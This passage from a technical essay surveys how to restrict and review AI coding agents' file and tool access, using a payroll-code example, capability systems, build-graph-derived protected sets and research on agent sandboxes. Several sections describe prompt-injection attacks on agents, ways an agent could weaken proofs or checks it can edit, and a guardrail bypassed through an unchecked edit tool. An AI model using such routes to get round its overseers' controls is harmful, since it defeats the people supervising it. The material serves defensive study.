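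OpenAI's equivalent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer rejected seven of the remaining 720.

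Neither classifier, however accurate, would normally check the payroll change to common/roles.py before the merge. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project without consulting its classifier, because the team can review those edits later in version control. OpenAI's agent can edit files in its workspace without leaving the sandbox, so those edits don't go to its classifier either.

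### AgentBouncer and its fixed-rule rival

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, published in November, use a model to judge the system calls that an agent's tools make. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision in the same run that covers the call, or a match in a list of 60 generally permitted operations, such as reading system libraries.
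3. If it finds neither, a model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the call appears, the surer the model must be that it is safe.
4. The kernel carries out the call or returns a permission error. The program that made the call can continue either way.

An average run without an attack needed 28,167 decisions. The model made only about eight of them, and the list and the earlier decisions settled the rest. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent per task.

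The test combined ordinary programming tasks with 340 attacks. The attacks delivered each of 85 harmful goals in four ways: through an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and code in the repository that ran with the tests. Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against fixed rules, and with a version of AgentBouncer that had no model and refused anything not on its list.

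| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | not applicable |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer wrongly blocked an operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls still succeeded because the tools didn't need that operation.

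AgentSpec's rules were both too strict and too loose. One rule refused any command that started Python, which blocked many attacks but also much of the agent's normal testing. Still, 89.41% of the attacks through a malicious tool succeeded, because nothing in the text of the call looked harmful. The rules had been written for the attack collection that Joos and Pradel based their test on, so they might do worse against other attacks. The version without a model let no attack through, but it also stopped the agent from saving its changes. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that always need the same files.

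AgentBouncer protects the machine and its data, not the meaning of the code the agent writes. Joos and Pradel explicitly leave out poor code changes that do no direct harm. In the payroll case, the model would receive a request to write to common/roles.py, but not the content to be written. The task requires writing to that file, so nothing in the request would justify blocking it. Because of the same limitation, AgentBouncer let through 5 of 20 attacks that added harmful code to a file the shell runs at startup.

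### Machine-checked proof

The strongest check is a mathematical proof that the program follows the rule. A developer or an agent states the rule as a theorem about the code and writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Unlike a comparison of behaviour, a proof covers every possible role text and payment, including those nobody tested.

For the payroll system, the proof could have two parts:

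- The parser returns "approver" only if that word is a complete entry in the role text.
- The policy refuses every payment by a user without that role.

Once the agent changes the parser to drop anything in brackets, the first part is false for "approver (suspended)". No valid proof is then possible, so the merge fails even though auth/policy.py is unchanged.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to verify a proof that somebody gives it. The drawback is that it rejects even harmless changes if they come without a valid proof. An agent can write the proof, and the owner doesn't need to trust the agent, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. The owner may have to write the payment decision in a restricted form of the language, or in another language that the proof tools support.

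A proof covers only what the theorem describes. If the theorem takes the limits as given numbers, the proof can't reveal that a new library parses 010000 differently. An agent allowed to edit the theorem could also weaken it until the proof succeeds. Other checks could be weakened the same way if the agent may edit a reviewer's instructions or the inputs for a comparison. An ordinary path rule suits these files well, because the owner wants their exact contents to stay the same.

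## What do capabilities limit that path rules do not?

Capabilities limit what code can reach while it runs, such as files, network connections and other programs. The shared parser in common/roles.py needs none of these, because it only turns a line of text into a list of roles. If the payroll system gives the parser only that text, no later edit to the parser can make it send salaries to another machine. Capabilities don't restrict the payroll system's decisions, which a reviewer, a comparison of behaviour or a proof has to check.

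### One reference for the name and the right

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a programming blog, traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on how one computer could run many people's programs at once. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a section of memory, and records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it has no way to request an object that isn't on the list.

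Any program can write down the path auth/policy.py, so a path, unlike a capability, is not enough to grant access. The system also needs other information, usually the identity of the user who started the program. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for rights that a program has merely because of who runs it. Every command that a coding agent starts has the developer's ambient authority over the whole repository, unless a sandbox restricts it.

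Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a folder-based permission failed at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics there, so the operating system let it write to any file in the folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

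Hardy considers several repairs that amount to path rules. The compiler could reject output names in other folders, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. Tymshare's conditions for opening a file eventually needed 14 logical operators.

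The problem was that the compiler had rights from two sources, the user and its own installation, and no way to specify which to use. With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler has a separate reference to the statistics file. The user has no reference to the billing file, so can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy's company sold a capability-based system, so the essay's claim that such systems turned out smaller and fast deserves some caution, but the argument about the compiler doesn't depend on that claim.

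A coding agent that reads a stranger's issue report and acts with the developer's rights is in much the same position as the compiler. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the problem with two agents. One searched the web and had no access to the door lock, which the other controlled. Hidden instructions made the first agent ask the second to open the front door, and the second agent opened it.

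Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, develops the same idea inside programs, under the name object capabilities. In an object-capability language, a reference to an object is the right to use it. Code can start with a reference, create the object, or receive the reference from other code that has it. The language must not offer a function that opens any file by name, because that would bring back ambient authority.

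### What happens when code moves

Suppose the payroll system's startup code opens config/roles.yml for reading and passes the open file to the function that decides payments. An agent then moves that function from auth/policy.py to access/policy.py. The function can still read the limits in the file but not change them, because its caller still passes it the same read-only file. When the agent extracts the role parser into common/roles.py, the parser receives only the text of a role. Nobody has to update a rule for the new file, because access comes with the reference passed to the code and doesn't depend on the code's location.

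A rule that grants rights by location would need review after both changes. If only code under auth/ may read the limits, the moved function stops working until someone widens the rule to include access/, which also lets all the other code in access/ read the limits.

Renaming config/roles.yml doesn't affect the running system either, because the file is already open. But at the next start, some code has to find the file by name again. Capabilities limit such lookups to a few places, which the owner can review and protect with an ordinary path rule. A program that has the file open still sees the old contents after Git or an editor replaces the file, so a program that needs the current version should hold a capability for the folder.

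### Capabilities in ordinary software

Course notes from the University of Washington list several repairs for Hardy's compiler. It could switch between user identities, or check every filename against the user's rights, which leaves a gap between check and use. Or the caller could pass an open file descriptor instead of a name. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system since 2012, supports the last approach. After a program enters Capsicum's capability mode, it can't open files by their full path or make new network connections on its own. It can use only the descriptors it already has, what it can reach through them, and any that another process sends it. A decompression program can open its input and output files and enter this mode before it starts processing untrusted data. If the data then exploits a flaw in the program, the attacker can reach only those two files.

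Programmers have to rearrange a program so that it acquires everything it needs first. This is easy for a decompressor but hard for a program that discovers which files it needs as it runs. Engineers at Google ported Capsicum to Linux, but Linux never adopted it.

Programs in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that browsers and servers can run, can only compute and call functions that their host supplies. WebAssembly's system interface, WASI, supplies file functions that work relative to folders the host has opened for the program. If the host opens no folders, the program can't open any files through WASI. Within an open folder, the runtime still has to resolve names correctly, so path mistakes can still occur. Until a 2024 fix, the runtime Wasmtime failed to block certain Windows device names if they contained superscript digits.

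JavaScript packages normally have all the rights of the process they run in. LavaMoat, a tool from the developers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, runs each package in its own compartment and gives it only the built-in functions that a policy file lists for it. Such a policy might well have stopped the event-stream attack, because the hidden code in flatmap-stream needed access to files and the network, which a package for rearranging streams has no reason to use. LavaMoat would have had to cover the build of the targeted wallet as well as the finished program, because the attack changed another package's code during the build. LavaMoat can generate the policy from the packages' code, so someone has to review changes to the policy after an update. A package that needs the network for legitimate reasons can still misuse it.

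Java's Security Manager shows how much work this can take. From 1998, it let administrators grant permissions to code based on where the code came from, for example letting one library read files under a certain folder. When code tried to open a file, Java examined the chain of method calls behind the request and normally refused if any caller lacked permission. Trusted code could exempt its own callers from this check, but its programmer had to mark each place where it did so. Administrators had to know which permissions an application and all its libraries would need, and few applications used the Security Manager. Java's developers also had to maintain permission checks in more than a thousand library methods. They deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, in 2025.

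That history is evidence against fine-grained permissions inside one process, but less direct evidence against capabilities. The Security Manager attached rights to code and checked them when the code named a resource, so each library method that touched a resource needed a check. In a capability language, code cannot call a resource it has no reference to. The Security Manager's checks also examined the current chain of callers, which is a problem for payroll because a parser that returns a wrong role and finishes is no longer in that chain when another method acts on the role. Like the Security Manager, capabilities require someone to decide what each component should get, and LavaMoat generates policies to try to reduce that work.

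### Code that does not compile without permission

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, bring capabilities to agents through the type system of a programming language. A type tells the compiler what kind of value something is and where a program may use it. In Haskell, the language they chose, types also show whether code can affect anything outside itself. Their system, ELBA, handles a request in three steps:

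1. A model receives the request, a list of functions it may use, and the type that the result must have. It writes a Haskell program.
2. The compiler checks the program against that type. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. If the check succeeds, the program runs. It can start further agents, which work under the same limits or stricter ones.

For file access, the program receives a value of type `Path` that stands for one folder. The functions for reading and writing accept only a `Path`, so a program that passes the text "/etc/passwd" to the reading function fails at step 2. The program can't turn arbitrary text into a `Path`. It can only make a new `Path` by adding a name to one it already has.

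That operation still checks names while the program runs. It follows symbolic links and refuses any result outside the original folder. Every file access depends on this one function, unlike in Node.js, where the checks are scattered, but the function still has to be correct. If a `Path` stores text instead of an open descriptor, the file it refers to can also change between the check and the use.

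Zhou and colleagues compare ELBA with rules that match the text of shell commands. In March 2026, because of a fault, Claude Code checked only the first part of some compound commands against its rules. This fault can't occur in ELBA, because the agent never writes shell commands.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the file capabilities, but they tested two other uses of the same method. In the first, an agent compiling bibliographies could write only entries of a type that the library creates from records in DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The type guarantees that an entry came from DBLP, but not that the paper is relevant to the topic.

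The second test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent takes for an instruction. ELBA labelled data by source and restricted what an agent could do after reading untrusted data. The test used the workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. All four models resisted every ordinary attack even without the restrictions, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse case by making any helper agent that read the planted text follow it. The table shows the results of 735 runs per model and setting.

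| Model | Attacks that succeeded without restrictions | With restrictions | Tasks completed without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 0% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.4% | 0% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.5% | 0% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 0% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The restrictions stopped every attack, even though the compromised agents tried to do what the attacker wanted. The restrictions also reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and almost half, because they block some legitimate uses of outside data.

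*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala's experimental capture checking, which records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. An agent requests access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would keep that access after the block ends. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can process it only with functions that hold no capabilities and so cannot send it anywhere.

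Two models each ran 131 trials in a project that contained secrets. Without the wrapper, secrets appeared in the output of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 trials and of MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the wrapper, neither model leaked any. MiniMax M2.5 solved slightly fewer of 300 real software issues when it wrote Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls (41.7% versus 43.3%, a difference of five issues).

Odersky and colleagues don't try to ensure that results are correct, and they note that the compiler's guarantees end when the agent starts an external program. The payroll repository's test suite is such a program and could still rewrite auth/policy.py. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. The owner would also have to switch off the agent's usual file and shell tools, or the agent could use those instead.

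### CaMeL's tags

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses the word "capability" differently, for tags that record a value's sources and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

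Unlike a capability to a file or a mail server, these tags record where data came from and grant no right to use anything. Recording the source helps because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits email also permits an injected instruction to send secrets by email. Checking the data's source can distinguish that email from a legitimate one.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger loss of performance with newer models. On the 21 chat tasks without attacks, CaMeL completed 4 to 6, depending on the model, and ELBA completed 8 to 10. With their data policies switched off, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18, so most of the loss came from the policies rather than from CaMeL's use of two models. The comparison covers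 only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and CaMeL is a rival to Zhou and colleagues' own system. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

CaMeL's plan does not suit programming well, because the first model has to write it before any model has read the data. An agent asked to fix the staff directory usually has to read the code to find out which files to change.

Even a correct plan can use a wrong value. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to give the owner's daughter access to a house, using the ID in a recent message. The plan was right, but an attacker had planted text in the message that replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A policy could block any ID that comes from a message, but it would then block the legitimate request too.

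CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which allows rules about the order of calls. A payroll owner could require that every edit to the shared parser be followed later in the plan by a comparison of payment decisions. The check is conservative about loops and may reject some safe plans.

### Permissions that are not capabilities

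Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. It refuses any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If the proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

it allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, makes this comparison, so planted text can't talk it into treating a wider policy as a narrower one.

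Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The agents remained about as useful as before. These figures are for a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the reviewer had to decide on only 6% of the proposed changes.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text might cause a policy update to relax the rules. The solver guards against this only if whoever approves expansions reads them. The paper also notes that the guarantees are only as good as the policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies.

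Progent would help the payroll owner when a task needs more access than its first policy allows. Suppose the first policy for the staff directory task allows edits only under staff/. When the agent finds the parser in common/roles.py, the new policy has to include that file, and the solver reports an expansion. The maintainer learns, as with the allowed-files list on GitHub, that the directory fix needs shared code, but still has to notice that payments use that code too. A Progent rule about a file checks the path in the tool call's arguments, so an alias can escape it like any other path rule.

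SEAgent, a defence proposed by Ji and colleagues, labels tools, agents and databases. It keeps a graph of which of them have passed information to which others, and checks the graph against its policies before each tool call. One policy blocks a moderately or highly sensitive action if unfiltered outside information could have led to it. The labels work like those in SELinux, which inspired the policy language. They differ from capabilities because an agent holds no reference that grants it the right to act.

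SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39.1% had succeeded against an unprotected agent. It had little effect on ordinary tasks overall. In one test, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% with SEAgent, but for tasks with two tools it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. People had corrected the labels by hand, and SEAgent allows anything that matches no policy, so the results depend on good labels and complete policies. A coding agent could be hard to label well. If the owner labels public issue reports as unfiltered and file edits as sensitive, that policy would stop the agent from reading a bug report and then fixing the bug.

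*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) arranges resources in hierarchies similar to folders. A permission combines a position in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. For each call, a function supplied by the application returns the permissions needed, and AC4A refuses the call unless the user's grants cover all of them. In a flight-booking demonstration, permission to read June's calendar did not let the agent read July's or add an event.

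In AC4A, the same permission applies whether an agent uses a programming interface or a web page, so an owner doesn't have to write separate rules for every tool. But AC4A relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly. If a calendar function reads until mid-February but reports only January, AC4A won't detect the difference. Sharma and Grossman give two case studies but no attack rates, and they state that access control "cannot ensure that the *correct* action is performed".

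### The payroll system with capabilities

Suppose the owner confines the shared parser, so that it receives a role text, returns a list of roles, and holds no other capability. An agent later edits the parser, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

| What the edited parser tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the role texts to another machine | fails |
| Read employees' bank details | fails |
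| Rewrite auth/policy.py | fails |
| Return "approver" for "approver (suspended)" | succeeds, and the payment goes through |

A path rule for auth/ wouldn't hold any of these edits for approval. Confinement prevents the first three without anyone reviewing the parser, which helps considerably if the parser comes from a dependency. It doesn't prevent the fourth, because the parser is supposed to return roles. Nor does it stop the new parsing library from reading 010000 as ten thousand, since the library needs access only to the text of config/roles.yml.

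Confinement is also hard in Python. Any Python module can import the standard functions for files and networks, and code can often inspect the objects it holds and reach others that nobody passed to it. Victor Stinner wrote a sandbox for untrusted code inside a Python process, but abandoned it in 2013 because he considered it broken by design. The owner could run the parser in a separate process or compile it to WebAssembly, but either would add a lot of complexity for a parser that only splits text at commas.

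Some code has to hold powerful capabilities, and confinement doesn't protect that code from being edited. If one module holds the connection used to send payment instructions to the bank, an agent allowed to edit that module can make it send payments without the check in auth/policy.py. No capability check fails, because the program already has the right to use the connection. The code that grants capabilities at startup is equally sensitive. The attacker behind the xz backdoor added a stray dot to a build test for xz's Landlock sandbox. The test then always failed, so builds that used it left out the sandbox. Ordinary path rules are useful for files like these because they are few and seldom need to change.

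The owner could also redesign the decision so that it depends less on the parser, much as ELBA's bibliography agent could write only entries from DBLP. The payment code would accept only a special `Approver` value, and one module under auth/ would create such values from the personnel records. No text returned by common/roles.py could then make anyone an approver. In Python, this would prevent only accidental violations, since any module could create the value itself, but Haskell's compiler could rule that out. The module that creates the values would then have to identify suspended employees correctly, and if it failed to, the payment would go through as before.

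## How can a protected set be kept complete as code moves, and at what cost?

The rule for auth/ became outdated because its owner listed the files once and the code kept moving. The owner can keep path rules, which take little computation to check, and have a program recompute the paths from whatever the payment decision currently depends on.

### Deriving the paths

1. Name the behaviour by naming the code that produces it, here the function in auth/policy.py that approves or refuses a payment.
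2. Compute which files this code depends on, using a source that the agent doesn't control.
3. If a tool loads everything in a folder, add the whole folder, so that the set includes files created later.
4. At every merge, compute the set for the versions before and after the change. Hold the change if it touches a file in either set.
5. Show the maintainer which files the change moves into or out of the set. After approval, write the new list into the path rules that the harness and the code host check.

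If F is the set of files that a change touches, and R and R′ are the old and new versions of the repository, step 4 holds the change when

F ∩ (A(R, t) ∪ A(R′, t)) ≠ ∅.

Using only the new set would let a single change edit a file and disconnect it from the decision. Using only the old set would miss new files in a folder that a tool loads.

In the payroll example, the agent's first refactoring changes auth/policy.py, so the job holds it for review, as the old rule did. The maintainer now also sees that common/roles.py has become part of the payment decision. When the agent later changes how the parser treats brackets, the job holds that change too, but the maintainer still has to notice that it lets suspended approvers back in.

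The job must run the main branch's copy of its own script and settings, because an agent that could edit them could shorten the list. The list can come from several sources, each with different gaps:

| Source of the list | What it can leave out |
|---|---|
| Build graph: what each part of the system declares that it needs | anything nobody declared |
| Import graph: what the import statements in the code name | configuration files, and modules chosen while the program runs |
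| The deployment tool's record of its own inputs | anything the tool did not load itself |
| A manifest that people review | whatever they forgot |
| A recording of the files opened during a test run | files that only a different run would open |

Hossen gives Terraform as an example of a tool that records its inputs. A saved Terraform plan contains the configuration it came from, and applying the plan carries out exactly the planned operations. An agent's own list, which can vary from run to run, is only a proposal to compare with one of these sources.

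Adding whole folders to the protected set leads to some needless approvals. In Hossen's test with Helm, both agents listed 62 files, while the audit had found 43 decisive ones. The extras included documentation and test templates. Adding whole folders can also miss decisive files. In two of Hossen's three tasks with several decisive files, one of those files was outside the folders that held the rest.

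### Asking a build system

Bazel is a build system that Google released as open source. Developers describe each part of a project, called a target, in a file named BUILD. The description lists the target's source files, the other targets it needs, and any data files it reads when it runs. Bazel combines these descriptions into a graph and provides a language for querying it. If the payroll system used Bazel, the owner could ask:

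| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| `kind("source file", deps(//auth:policy))` | every source file the payment decision depends on, directly or indirectly |
| `buildfiles(deps(//auth:policy))` | the BUILD files and build scripts that define those dependencies |
| `somepath(//auth:policy, //common:roles)` | one chain of dependencies that puts the shared parser in the set |
| `rdeps(//..., //common:roles)` | everything that uses the shared parser |

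The first query would return auth/policy.py, common/roles.py and config/roles.yml, along with any library files in the graph. A maintainer reviewing a fix for the staff directory would learn from the last query that payments use the same parser. If an agent moved the policy and deleted the old target, the first query would fail with an error, whereas a path pattern would silently stop matching.

The second query matters because, according to Bazel's documentation, `deps` leaves out the BUILD files. An agent that could edit those files could remove a dependency from the graph while the code still used it. Bazel's *Dependencies* states that Bazel's check for undeclared dependencies cannot be complete. Some omissions show up in tests, because Bazel runs each test in an isolated folder that contains only the declared data files. If someone removed `config/roles.yml` from the declaration, a test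 that reads the limits from that file would fail.

The graph can also contain too much, because a query covers every possible build configuration, including features the team never uses. It can also miss the files that set library versions. In a Bazel issue from November 2025, copied by Good First Issue (2025), a developer found that the query graph didn't connect a Go target to go.mod, the file that lists its dependencies. The payroll owner should therefore check whether requirements.lock appears in the graph and, if not, add it by name.

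### Restricting who may depend on what

Build systems can also reject new dependencies, which catches some moves before they need a review. In Bazel's *Visibility*, each target lists the packages that may use it, by default only its own, and a build that breaks this restriction fails. If only auth/ may use the payroll system's target for sending payment instructions to the bank, no other module can declare a dependency on that target and send payments without going through the policy. The deps query can't provide this protection because it finds what the policy uses, not code that bypasses the policy.

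Visibility in Bazel limits who may use a target, but the payroll owner also wants to limit what auth/policy.py may use. Buck's *Visibility* describes `within_view`, a setting for this in a build system from Meta. Pants' *Validating dependencies* describes rules that can apply to anything from a whole folder tree to a single file. The Chromium browser project lists in each folder which other folders its code may include, and automated jobs check the lists. If a rule had allowed auth/ to use only its own files, the agent's first refactoring would have failed the check, and the maintainer would have had to decide whether payments should depend on common/.

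These checks rely on people to grant exceptions carefully. Chromium used to require approval from a folder's owners before other code could start using the folder's code. In Chromium's *PSA* (2024), Andrew Grieve told developers that this was usually "just a rubber stamp review" and planned to drop the requirement unless a folder's owners asked to keep it. In *Fwd*, danakj (2024) forwarded the message to the owners of the content layer, pointing out that these reviews were the main way they kept its layering intact. For most folders the reviews may have been a waste of time, but the payroll owner would want to keep them for auth/.

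The restrictions also apply only to builds that enforce them. Bazel has an option that turns visibility checks off, and running a Python file directly bypasses Bazel.

### What static graphs miss

Many Python projects have no build graph, so the owner would have to compute dependencies from the code. A tool that reads code without running it can miss connections that form only when the program runs. In *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026), Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used Joern, a code analysis tool, to compute which functions two Python programs could reach from their starting points, then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 functions classed as unreachable ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains, 19 of 24 ran.

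A few missing connections caused much of the error. In asciinema, adding four connections to the graph would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The program often passed a class or function as a value and called it later, and Joern did not follow these calls.

The two programs aren't a fair sample, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose cases where Joern disagreed with a graph that people had drawn by hand. A protected set also only has to list files, which are easier to find than individual calls. If auth/policy.py imports common/roles.py, all of common/roles.py belongs in the set, even if the tool can't tell which of its functions run. But a file-level graph still misses a plugin that the program finds by scanning a folder, or a module whose name comes from a configuration file. Java has the same problem with classes that a program loads by a computed name. *Agentic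 Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) gives an example in which a well-known analyser drops such a class without warning the user that the graph is incomplete.

The owner can reduce these gaps by running the payment tests, recording every file the program opens, and adding those files to the computed set. A file's absence from the recording isn't a reason to remove it from the set, because a file that one run didn't open may matter in another. Neither method finds dependencies outside the repository. If the payroll system read its limits from a database, someone could raise them without a commit.

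### Keeping the protected part small

The owner could instead rearrange the code so that the payment decision depends on very little. The parser would go back into auth/policy.py. The limits would move to a plain text file, auth/limits.txt, and a few lines in auth/policy.py would read it and reject anything but ordinary decimal numbers, so the decision would no longer need the parsing library. Its authority set would then be two files, both already under the rule for auth/. A single query could check at every merge that this remains true:

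`kind("source file", deps(//auth:policy)) except //auth/...:*`

The result should be empty, apart from files belonging to Bazel's own tools, which an option leaves out.

Security engineers have long followed this approach. Anderson required a reference monitor small enough to test completely, and Saltzer and Schroeder's first design principle was to keep protection mechanisms small and simple. The US Defense Department's criteria of the 1980s used the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that enforce its security policy. For the two highest ratings, designers had to exclude from this base any code that enforcement didn't need. The same reasoning applies to repositories, because people can review every change to two files but not to 133.

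The effect on the number of approvals is large. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for the payroll system, the chance that a task touches the protected set is:

| Protected set | Files | Tasks that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Small core | 2 | 1.5% |
| The current folder rule | 12 | 9% |
| A derived set of moderate size | 40 | 27% |
| A third of the system | 133 | 70% |

A small core also has drawbacks. It brings back the duplicate parser that the maintainer had asked the agent to remove. If the format of the role texts changes, somebody has to update the copy in auth/, and until then the two parts of the system may treat different people as approvers. The finance department would need approval for its twice-yearly limit changes, although the owner may consider that an advantage. The next agent that tidies the repository may suggest merging the parsers again, so the query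 has to stay in place.

Some decisions, such as a tax calculation that draws on every kind of employee record, depend on much of the system. The owner may not be able to separate out a core for these, and in that case a derived set is the better choice, even if it is large.

### Testing a rule set

Owners can test whether their rules survive restructuring by restructuring a copy of the repository. Each test has two steps. The first moves part of the protected behaviour without changing any payment decision, which the tester confirms by comparing decisions before and after. The second edits the moved part so that a decision does change. The score is the share of second edits that the rules hold for approval. For the payroll system, five such tests would give these results:

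| First step | Second step | Rule for auth/ | Derived set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the parser to common/roles.py | accept suspended approvers | missed | held |
| Move the policy to access/, leaving a shim | skip the limit check | missed | held |
| Move the second-approver amount to config/roles.yml | add three zeros | missed | held if BUILD lists the file |
| Generate auth/limits.py with a script | double every limit in the script | missed unless the team stores the output | held |
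| Load role definitions from every file in a folder | add a file with a new role | missed | held if the set includes the folder |

The rule for auth/ catches at most one of the five edits, while the derived set catches between three and five. The owner can also learn what to fix from the two conditional results. The tester should also make some harmless edits elsewhere and count how many the rules hold, because otherwise a rule that held every edit would get a perfect score.

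This is a form of mutation testing, in which testers introduce small faults and count how many their checks detect. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) applies the method to access-control policies, making one faulty change to a policy at a time. One kind of change adds a rule where the policy had none, to test what the system does by default. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), such work mostly covers policies written in formal languages such as XACML. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) is closer to the payroll test because it leaves the checking tool unchanged and plants data leaks in apps to see which ones the tool misses.

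No published tool seems to keep a path-based protected set complete as code moves. The nearest equivalent is a test of CodeQL, a semantic analyser. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) found that CodeQL still flagged all 172 vulnerable flows after a model's plain refactoring, but missed some after rewrites by a model that had seen the alert. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for permissions that are too wide. It reads the instruction files that agents follow, removes one requested permission at a time, and checks whether the agent can still complete its task. It flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. It can show that a permission is unnecessary, but not that a protected set lacks a file.

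A test should also go through the real enforcement point, because a correct list is useless if the check never runs. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes limiting an agent to two source folders with a small program meant to check each file write. The agent made its edits with a different tool, `apply_diff`, so the check never ran. Eisele discovered this only by reading the tool calls, because the task had succeeded and its tests had passed. When Eisele extended the check to `apply_diff`, it blocked an edit to a permitted file because the path wasn't where the documentation said it would be.

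### How much attention approvals get

A complete protected set only ensures that somebody receives a request for approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they review an agent's code and how closely they look at actions before approving them. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. The most common kind was access to the internet or outside tools (36% of respondents), and the least common was reading secrets (21%).

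Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The percentages may therefore not apply to developers in general.

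Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved risky actions without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only an association, but it supports checks at the merge, because a held merge always comes with a diff, whereas many prompts show only a command. An uninformative approval request played a part in 31 of the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. One prompt showed only the command to run a setup script, and approving it allowed whatever the script contained. A request based on a derived set could also include its reason, for example that auth/policy.py uses common/roles.py.

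Observed behaviour is consistent with the survey. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. The planted dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Testers should always have refused it, but the share who did fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with its classifier.

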